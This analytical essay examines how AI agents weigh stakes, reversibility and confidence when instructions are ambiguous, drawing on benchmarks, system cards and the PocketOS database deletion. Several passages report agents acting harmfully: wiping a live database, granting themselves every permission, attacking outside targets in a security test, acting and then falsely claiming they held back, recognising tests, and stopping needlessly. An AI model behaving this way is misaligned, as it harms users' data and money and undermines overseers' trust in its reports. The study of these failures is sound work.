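An agent can look careful by doing very little. *AgentAbstain* guards against this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25%.

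Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those on which they should have held back. Gemini passed 90.5% and 65.4% respectively. Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

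Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, by 13 and 22 points respectively, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

The benchmark gives mixed evidence about stakes. Each pair in its high-stakes category has an ordinary task and a version changed to make the requested action drastic. When models had completed the ordinary task, they held back on the drastic version about 52% of the time on average. The rate was 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 77.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some models evidently respond to extreme stakes, but many of these requests may be clear, so the result reflects the importance of the action more than the consequences of misreading the request.

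The other comparison is between tasks that change something, such as sending an email, and tasks that only produce a report. Counting only pairs in which the model had completed the ordinary task, models correctly held back 57.2% of the time when the task would change something and 58.6% when it wouldn't. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task would change something. The two groups contain different tasks, and a wrong report can also do harm, but models that took reversibility into account should have held back more often on tasks that change something.

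In the hardest category, as with the old folder, the instruction is clear but the evidence conflicts with it. In one task, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's label gives the year as 2024, but the official register gives 2025. Models got 28% of such pairs right. In 74% of the failures across the categories where the warning appeared during the task, the agent had already received the warning from a tool and carried on, so looking harder would not have helped.

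Seven models held back too late, canceling a flight before they noticed that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

### When the agent can ask

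Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *DRIFT-BENCH* whether asking the user questions helps models complete a faulty request. They began with tasks that at least two of three moderately capable models could complete, then added one of four faults to each: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or altered detail, or ambiguous wording. Seven models attempted the original tasks, the faulty versions with no way to ask questions, and the faulty versions with a simulated user who could answer questions.

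On tasks involving files and databases, the faults reduced scores by an average of 41% to 50%, depending on the fault. Models recovered part of the loss when they could ask questions. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, scored 84.8% on the original tasks, 46.3% when details were missing or altered, and 68.7% when it could also ask about those details.

On tasks that used outside services, letting models ask questions lowered their scores, by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Some models formatted their commands wrongly after switching to conversation. Others mistook a technical error for a problem with the request and gave up. Models also recovered less often when simulated users avoided giving details, succeeding 56.6% of the time, compared with more than 67% when users answered logically or quickly.

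Bao and colleagues also calculated a safe action rate, the share of tasks involving high-risk tools in which the agent did not use such a tool before asking a useful question. The rate was nearly 60% for unclear goals but only about 29% for false assumptions and faulty details.

This measure can be too harsh or too lenient. An agent that finds the missing detail in the database and acts correctly counts as unsafe because it didn't ask, while one that gives up without touching anything counts as safe. The rate also has no low-risk comparison, so it can't show whether the danger made the agents more careful.

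### Results for newer models

Newer models do considerably less damage in their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test in simulated workplace applications such as email, sales and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy that told the model when to get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

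| Rate of unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosing data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

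The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths, so the older model was able to pause before a purchase but often didn't without a rule requiring it. GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well without the policy as with it, which suggests that training can give a model some of the judgment that the agents in UnderspecBench lacked.

The test doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra weighs the three conditions, because it did not vary how much a mistake would matter or whether anyone could undo it. The model may just be more careful about everything. The published table also lists only bad outcomes, so a model that finished none of the tasks would score zero on every line. GPT-5.6 Sol already rarely took destructive actions, which leaves little room to measure progress. OpenAI warns that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

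OpenAI also measured how often models caused outcomes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too broadly. GPT-6 Astra caused them about a ninth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and about a quarter as often as a rival's model, Claude Fable 5.1.

In another test in the September system card, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI attributes such behavior in coding mainly to eagerness to finish the task and to the assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

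Many of these mistakes are departures that widen an instruction's scope. One user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes once they met certain conditions. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every permission available on the chat, code and task systems, and let it act without approval for each action. The user clearly wanted a helper that could work alone, and some extra access may have been necessary, but the model should have asked before granting all of it.

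GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so recognizing the test probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Explicit wording made a large difference in another test in the system card. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The harm would have been just as serious in both versions. However,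 the model often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real targets.

Anthropic also tests for destructive actions, and has used one test with an artificial backend and another that resamples Claude Code sessions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a request to end one particular evaluation. The target was clear, but the model carried out the request in a way that stopped every evaluation for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

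When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it found that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. If so, better recognition of ambiguity would not have prevented them.

Outsiders can't easily check how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec's clauses on taking actions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) released 596 prompts that test 225 specific points in the spec. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with 87% of them and GPT-4o with 72%. But the prompts cover only text conversations, and OpenAI left agentic settings to its internal tests. A model that gives good advice about backups in conversation may still delete a folder without backing it up.

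### What a good test should vary

A test of the three conditions has to vary them separately and in combination. Suppose researchers use the request "delete the drafts" and ask whether the assistant also deletes the autosaved copies. They can control its confidence with a record of earlier clean-ups, in which the user wanted the copies gone either 12 times out of 20 or 19 times out of 20. The copies can be worth 5 units or 50, and the assistant can delete them permanently or in a way that the user can reverse for 0.4 units. If a question takes half a unit and a leftover set of copies is a nuisance of 1 unit, the decision rule gives these answers:

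| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Copies worth 5, deletion reversible | Delete | Delete |
| Copies worth 50, deletion reversible | Delete | Delete |
| Copies worth 5, deletion permanent | Ask | Delete |
| Copies worth 50, deletion permanent | Ask | Ask |

The value of the copies changes the right answer only when the deletion is permanent and the assistant is 95% sure. Researchers who varied the value only at 60% confidence would see no change in even an ideal assistant's behavior, and might conclude that it ignored the stakes. None of the three benchmarks tests every combination of stakes, reversibility and confidence. UnderspecBench varies reach and reversibility together, AgentAbstain makes one change per pair, and Drift-Bench doesn't vary the danger.

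The test also needs cases like the old folder, where following the words is destructive. Otherwise, an assistant that always does as little as possible will seem to have good judgment. In other tasks, following the words should be the safer choice, as with revoking the passwords of people who have left a company. Researchers should also vary how much harm a misreading would cause while keeping the action equally important, as with the two Sams who might receive the notes.

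Scoring agents only on completed tasks rewards guessing. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success in UnderspecBench, at 36.8% of all runs, but it also crossed a boundary in 46.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code had a safe success in only 21.4% of runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%. Scoring only on caution would rank Haiku above DeepSeek-v4 and give a perfect score to an agent that did nothing. It would also hide needless stopping, which made up most of the leading models' errors in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*.

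Which agent is better depends on how large a loss each kind of failure causes. Suppose an unfinished task causes a loss of 2 units, whether or not the agent asked a question. If crossing a boundary causes a loss of 1 unit, DeepSeek-v4 loses about 80 units per 100 runs and Haiku about 130. If crossing a boundary causes a loss of 50 units, DeepSeek-v4 loses about 2,350 and Haiku about 1,450. Researchers should therefore publish the rates of safe success, harmful action and needless stopping separately, so that developers can weight them by the losses their own users would face.

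## Where the three conditions conflict

The three conditions often disagree. A mistake can be permanent but trivial, or easy to undo but harmful while it lasts. An assistant then needs a way of combining its estimates, and there are at least four:

- With a veto, one failed condition is enough to rule out a departure. This is the plain proposal.
- With a fixed order of priority, the assistant compares its options on the most important condition and moves to the next only if they tie.
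- With lowest expected cost, the decision rule used so far, it weights each loss by its probability.
- With smallest worst-case regret, also called minimax regret, it ignores the probabilities. For each option it finds the largest possible loss compared with the best choice in hindsight, then takes the option for which that loss is smallest.

### Five cases

1. "Delete the screenshot on my desktop." There is an identical copy in another folder, and the assistant thinks the user wants both gone. Deletion is permanent on this computer, but at worst the user has to take the picture again.
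2. "Close the old login page." The assistant thinks this includes the login service behind the page. Anyone could switch the service back on in a minute, but any staff who still use it would be locked out until somebody noticed.
3. "Renew all our insurance policies." One policy covers a house that the family apparently sold last month, so the assistant would leave it out. If the sale fell through, the house would be uninsured.
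4. "Submit the grant application in this folder." The total in the budget is lower than the sum of its lines, and the assistant thinks the total is a slip. The user is on a plane, the deadline is midnight, and the funder accepts no corrections.
5. "Label these photographs with the place names written on the back." The assistant would use modern names, such as Gdańsk for Danzig. There are 10,000 photographs, and somebody could correct a label by looking at the back again.

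In the table, a question loses 1 unit, and the last three columns give the expected loss from each option.

| | p | c_D | c_L | Follow the words | Depart | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Login service | 0.95 | 60 | 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Insurance | 0.99 | 1,000 | 50 | 49.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Grant | 0.7 | 40 | 100 | 70 | 12 | Not possible |
| One photograph | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |
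| All 10,000 photographs | 0.9 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 1 |

We need to specify the veto and the fixed order before we can apply them. Suppose the veto allows a departure only if somebody can undo it, a mistake would lose at most 5 units, and p is at least 0.75. Otherwise the assistant asks, or follows the literal wording if nobody can answer. Suppose the fixed order puts reversibility first, so the assistant rules out any option that might do permanent damage, unless every option might. It then chooses the option that could lose the least, and uses its confidence only to break ties.

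| | Veto | Fixed order | Lowest expected cost | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Ask | Ask | Depart | Depart |
| Login service | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Insurance | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Grant | Follow the words | Depart | Depart | Depart |
| One photograph | Depart | Depart | Depart | Depart |
| All 10,000 photographs | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Under all four rules, the assistant asks about the login service and the insurance, because asking loses little compared with either mistake. Such cases make caution look sensible, but they don't help a developer choose between the rules. The decision about the login service depends on how long the outage would last. If somebody would notice within a few minutes, making c_D only 15, departing would have an expected loss of 0.75 and the assistant should switch the service off without asking.

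The veto does worst in the grant case. It forbids correcting the total because the correction would be permanent, so the assistant submits the uncorrected total, which is just as permanent and probably wrong. The expected loss is 70 units instead of 12. In the screenshot case, the veto adds only 0.9 units of avoidable loss, though an assistant may handle many such requests a day.

With the photographs, the assistant would depart from the literal wording under every rule if it considered one label at a time, and would ask the user if it considered the whole job. How it divides its work into decisions therefore matters more here than which rule it uses.

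### The trouble with a fixed order

The fixed order does well in the table partly because reversibility comes first. If confidence came first, the assistant would always act on the more likely reading, and would leave the house uninsured.

Always putting reversibility first can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose leaving the login service on would permanently overwrite some access logs that nobody reads, and nobody is available to answer the assistant's questions. Under this fixed order, the assistant must switch the service off even if it is 90% sure that the user wants it on, because any permanent loss, however trivial, outranks any temporary one.

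Philosophers call this structure lexical priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a view implies when an act only might violate the highest priority. Applied to an assistant that must above all avoid permanent damage, his three possible answers are:

- It may accept no risk at all. It can then do almost nothing, since nearly any action has some chance of doing permanent damage.
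- The priority applies only when damage is certain. It then almost never applies.
- The priority applies above some threshold of risk. The assistant can then have permission for each of two acts but not for both.

Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each of two deletions has an independent 4% chance of destroying something important. Each deletion is allowed on its own, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 7.8%. With a hundred such deletions, it is about 98%. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials, arguing that a court system that convicts without requiring certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

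Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised the problem earlier with the example of a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier means to kill them. An absolute ban on killing the innocent needs some rule for how sure a rescuer has to be of the skier's guilt before shooting.

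The veto also has this difficulty, because reversibility comes in degrees and a veto on irreversible acts needs a cutoff. If the cutoff is 90%, the assistant may take an action that can be undone 91% of the time but not one that can be undone 89% of the time, though the two are nearly equally risky. Expected loss has no such jump. If each deletion has a 4% chance of losing 100 units, one deletion has an expected loss of 4 and two have an expected loss of 8.

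Huemer also considers rescuing absolute bans by applying them only to things a person can be certain of, such as their own intentions, though he doubts that people are fully certain even of those. The idea is practical for software, however, because a program can check whether a file was on the user's list, or whether a payment exceeds $500, far more reliably than an assistant can estimate the chance of permanent harm.

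### When worst-case regret is useful

Although minimax regret doesn't use p, it leads to the same choices as expected cost in all five cases, partly by luck. The losses c_D and c_L are already regrets, so the rule selects the option with the smallest of c_D, c_L and k. An assistant using it would therefore delete the second screenshot even if it were 99% sure that the user wanted to keep it, because 0.5 is less than 1. It would also ask about the insurance at a confidence of 0.9999, when leaving the house out would have an expected loss of only 0.1. An assistant that always used this rule would ask far too many questions.

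The rule is more useful when the assistant can't reliably estimate p. In the grant example, the rule favors correcting the total because 40 is less than 100. Minimizing expected loss leads to the same choice whenever p is above about 0.29, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether p is 0.5 or 0.9.

An assistant can also use the rule when it knows the losses only as ranges. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes software that asks about whichever figure could reduce the worst-case regret most. It stops when the regret is acceptable or when more questions would be too much trouble. Suppose the assistant talks to the grant applicant before the flight and knows only that c_D is between 10 and 200 and c_L is between 50 and 150. For now it should follow the words, because the largest possible loss is then 150, compared with 200 if it departs from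 them. It should ask about c_L, because if the user says that it is below 100, the worst-case regret falls to 100.

This method asks questions mainly where the answers matter. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports that, in a test with 1,000 combinations of situation and action, the method asked no questions about most of them and up to eight about a few. It also did much better than maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome.

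Maximin counts harm that would occur whatever the assistant did. If the funder might reject the application under either budget, and rejection is the worst outcome, maximin ranks the two budgets equally. Regret leaves out that shared harm. A related problem arises in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that systems trained with a maximin objective can still learn the wrong goal, and argues that preventing this under every possible change of conditions requires minimizing worst-case regret.

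An assistant can have a small regret without understanding the user. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on policies for allocating donor hearts, points out that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. An assistant that has learned enough to choose between two budget totals may still know little about how the user would weigh a late application against an incomplete one.

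### One mistake behind all three estimates

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database believed that its command would affect only staging, the test copy. That belief would have made the deletion seem low-stakes, because staging holds no customers' bookings, and reversible, because developers can rebuild a test copy. It would also have made the deletion seem consistent with what the developer wanted. All three conditions appeared to hold, but the mistake about staging made all three estimates wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the whole deletion took nine seconds, which left no time to step in.

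An assistant can badly underestimate the danger if it treats its estimates as independent. Suppose it is 95% sure that a user wants a volume deleted, and puts the loss from a wrong deletion at 2 units because the volume seems to hold test data. There is a 2% chance that the volume holds live data. In that case, the chance that the user wants it deleted is only 10%, and a wrong deletion loses 5,000 units. The expected loss from deleting is:

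0.98 × 0.05 × 2 + 0.02 × 0.90 × 5,000 ≈ 90

If the assistant instead averages the chance of error and the loss separately, it gets 0.067 and about 102 units. Multiplying these gives only 6.8 units, about a thirteenth of the true figure, because the large loss occurs where confidence is low.

Here one false belief defeats all three of the veto's safeguards, even though they seem separate. Estimating each condition again would not help much. The assistant should instead find and check the facts that several of its estimates depend on. In the PocketOS case, it could have checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume.

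People also make the opposite error. The hosting company first suggested to PocketOS that the data was unrecoverable, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who wrongly believes that data is gone may, for example, overwrite a damaged disk with an old backup and destroy what a specialist could have saved.

### When waiting can't be undone

Waiting can cause harm because some options expire. For example, a volume deleted from Railway can be restored only within 48 hours. A rule that applies the three conditions only to departures from the instruction does not account for this harm.

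Suppose an administrator asks an assistant to delete five old volumes and goes away until Monday. On Friday evening, after deleting them, the assistant finds that an invoicing program was still using one. It can restore that volume with the administrator's undo link, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the administrator would want it back. Under the veto, 30% is too low for the assistant to depart from the instruction by restoring the volume, so it asks the administrator and waits. The undo window closes on Sunday, so the link no longer works when the administrator answers on Monday.

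If losing a volume that is still needed does 1,000 units of harm, waiting has an expected harm of 300. Restoring a volume the administrator wanted gone does perhaps 1 unit of harm, because they only have to delete it again. The assistant should therefore restore the volume before asking.

The fixed order avoids this mistake only if the assistant considers that waiting might do permanent damage. Developers should therefore apply the same tests to waiting as to acting, including how bad the result could be and whether anyone could reverse it.

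Travel bookings have the same problem on a smaller scale. *AgentAbstain* describes a user who wants to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that the seat is available before it cancels anything. But if only one window seat is left and the agent stops to ask whether the fare is acceptable, somebody else may take the seat. If the airline allows free holds, the agent can hold the seat, ask about the fare, and cancel the old flight last.

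### The same mistake many times

The assistant can settle all 10,000 photograph labels with one question because they all depend on the archivist's preference. The labels are therefore either all right or all wrong, and a 10% chance of losing 5,000 units gives an expected loss of 500 units. For N photographs, the assistant should ask if N(1 − p)c_D is greater than k, which here means more than 20 photographs.

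The case would be different if the archivist wanted modern names for 90% of the photographs and old names for the rest, depending on each picture's history. The average loss would still be 500 units, but the actual loss would now be close to 500 every time, and a single question would help only if the archivist could state the preference as a rule. The archivist could distinguish the two cases by checking 20 labels, since either all or none would be acceptable in the first case, while about two would be wrong in the second.

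When a plan succeeds only if every step is right, an agent can be confident in each step but not in the whole plan. If it is 95% sure of each of ten steps and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is about 60%. A veto on anything below 90% confidence would allow each step, but it should block the plan as a whole.

Mistakes also recur across users, because every copy of a model may misread a phrase in the same way. The archivist's assistant can ask one question in place of many, but the developer can't do this across users, because one user's answer doesn't settle what another user meant. The developer can still ask a few hundred people what they mean by "clean up" and correct the assistant's usual reading for everyone.

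Researchers call reliance on one shared system "algorithmic monoculture." *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument against it to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization, yet the organizations can be worse off together than if they had used noisier, independent judgments, because they all fail at once.

A developer might hope to catch misreadings by having several copies of the model vote. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured what such copies add. It gave 50 yes-or-no forecasting questions to groups of ten agents and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. If N agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

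N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For agents running the same model, the correlation between errors (ρ) was 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. These were forecasts, and errors about users' wishes may be less correlated, but agreement among ten copies about what a user wants is weak evidence that they are right.

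Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. A model that checks another's work will therefore approve many of the mistakes it would have made itself.

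Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been random and independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Part of this gap is appropriate, since weak applicants should do badly with most firms.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such comparisons, which is that whether models agree too much depends on how often independent models would agree, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Many exam questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, so even unrelated models might agree on it more than a third of the time.

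Shared errors can also make a reversible mistake irreversible in practice. Suppose a hosting company can restore 50 databases a day, and an update to a popular model causes 1,000 customers' assistants to each delete a database. Each assistant was right that the company could quickly undo a single deletion, but restoring all 1,000 databases takes 20 days.

### Rules and standards

All four ways of combining the conditions rely on the assistant's estimates. A developer could avoid most of these estimates with fixed rules, such as "never delete a file the user didn't name". Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

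In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding what to do and for courts judging what they did. People are also more likely to comply with a rule because they can more easily find out what it requires.

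Fixed rules are more worthwhile for acts that happen often. Suppose a developer spends 2,000 units of effort writing and testing a rule about deletions. Each use saves users and auditors 0.3 units of checking but loses 0.1 units on average because the rule doesn't quite fit. The net gain of 0.2 units per use makes up for the initial effort after 10,000 uses, which a popular assistant might reach within minutes.

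Fixed rules are also easier to predict and audit. A user who knows that an assistant never deletes files they didn't name can write instructions accordingly, and an auditor can detect a violation from the log of the assistant's commands. If an assistant instead minimizes expected harm and deletes the wrong file after reporting a confidence of 0.95, an auditor would need hundreds of similar cases to tell whether that figure was inflated. A standard like this also gives an agent more room to rationalize exceptions, as coding agents do when they decide that a requirement probably doesn't matter.

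The case for judgment over fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every situation, so rules cover some acts they shouldn't and miss others they should. For example, a rule that requires confirmation before deleting more than 20 files would make the assistant ask before deleting 21 empty files, but would let it delete a single file containing a thesis without asking.

The agent at PocketOS had rules of this kind. According to Gizmodo, one that it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted the database through the hosting company's API, which the rule's wording didn't cover, but an agent that considered the rule's purpose would have stopped.

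Rules can be detailed, however. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A developer could write a detailed rule with different limits for photographs, contracts and databases, or a simple standard such as "be careful with files". A detailed rule fits more cases, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

Kaplow's comparison also changes somewhat when an AI model makes the decision. A driver may have to hire a lawyer to find out what a standard requires, while an assistant can consider one in seconds. For an assistant, the main drawback of standards is that users can't predict its decisions and auditors have trouble checking them.

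### Fixed limits with judgment inside them

A developer can combine the two approaches by setting fixed limits and letting the assistant minimize expected cost within them. The limits might be:

- The assistant has only the access that the task needs, and the platform enforces this.
- It needs confirmation for any departure that could lose more than 100 units.
- It asks once before making the same kind of departure more than 20 times.

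Under this design, the assistant deletes the second screenshot, asks about the login service, the insurance and the photographs, and corrects the grant budget. These are the best choices in all five cases, but they are weak evidence for the design, because anyone who has seen the cases can choose limits that fit them.

The limit of 100 units causes some needless questions. If the assistant is 99.99% sure that the family doesn't want to insure the house, leaving the insurance out has an expected loss of 0.1 units, but the limit makes the assistant ask anyway and lose 1 unit. But suppose that in some of the cases where the assistant reports 99.99%, the true figure is 95%, so leaving it out has an expected loss of 50 units. The limit is then worthwhile if these make up more than about 1.8% of the cases where the assistant reports 99.99%, and current models' confidence is hardly accurate enough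 to rule that out.

The design still fails in emergencies. If both losses in the grant case were three times as large, c_D would be 120, and the limit would prevent the assistant from correcting the total. Since nobody can answer, it would follow the literal wording and lose 210 units on average instead of 36. The developer could add an exception for emergencies, like those for pilots and surgeons. But the assistant would then have to judge what counts as an emergency, and the limit was meant to avoid relying on its judgment.

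The limit of 100 units also depends on the assistant's own estimate of the loss. An agent that believes it is deleting test data will estimate the loss at 2 units and go ahead. Only the limit on access would have stopped the agent at PocketOS. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered access tokens restricted to a single project, but the token the agent found gave access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

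Overconfidence can still do a lot of damage below the limit. Suppose a wrong departure would lose 90 units and the assistant reports a confidence of 0.995. It calculates an expected loss of 0.45 units and doesn't ask. If it is right only 83% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on factual questions where its confidence was close to 1, the expected loss is about 15 units. Lowering the limit to 10 units would prevent this, but the assistant would then ask many more questions, causing approval fatigue.

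An assistant can unintentionally get around a limit on repeated departures by splitting up the work. If it gives 20 photographs to each of 500 sub-agents, none of them makes more than 20 departures, but together they relabel the whole collection without asking. A shared counter would fix this if the sub-agents agreed on which departures are of the same kind. They might disagree, for example, about whether modernizing a city's name and modernizing a street's name are the same kind of departure.

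Limits on a single assistant can't catch an error that causes small losses for many users. If a model misreads the same phrase for 100,000 people and each loses 3 units, each departure from the literal wording is well within the limits, but the total loss is 300,000 units. Only someone who compares reports from many accounts is likely to notice it.
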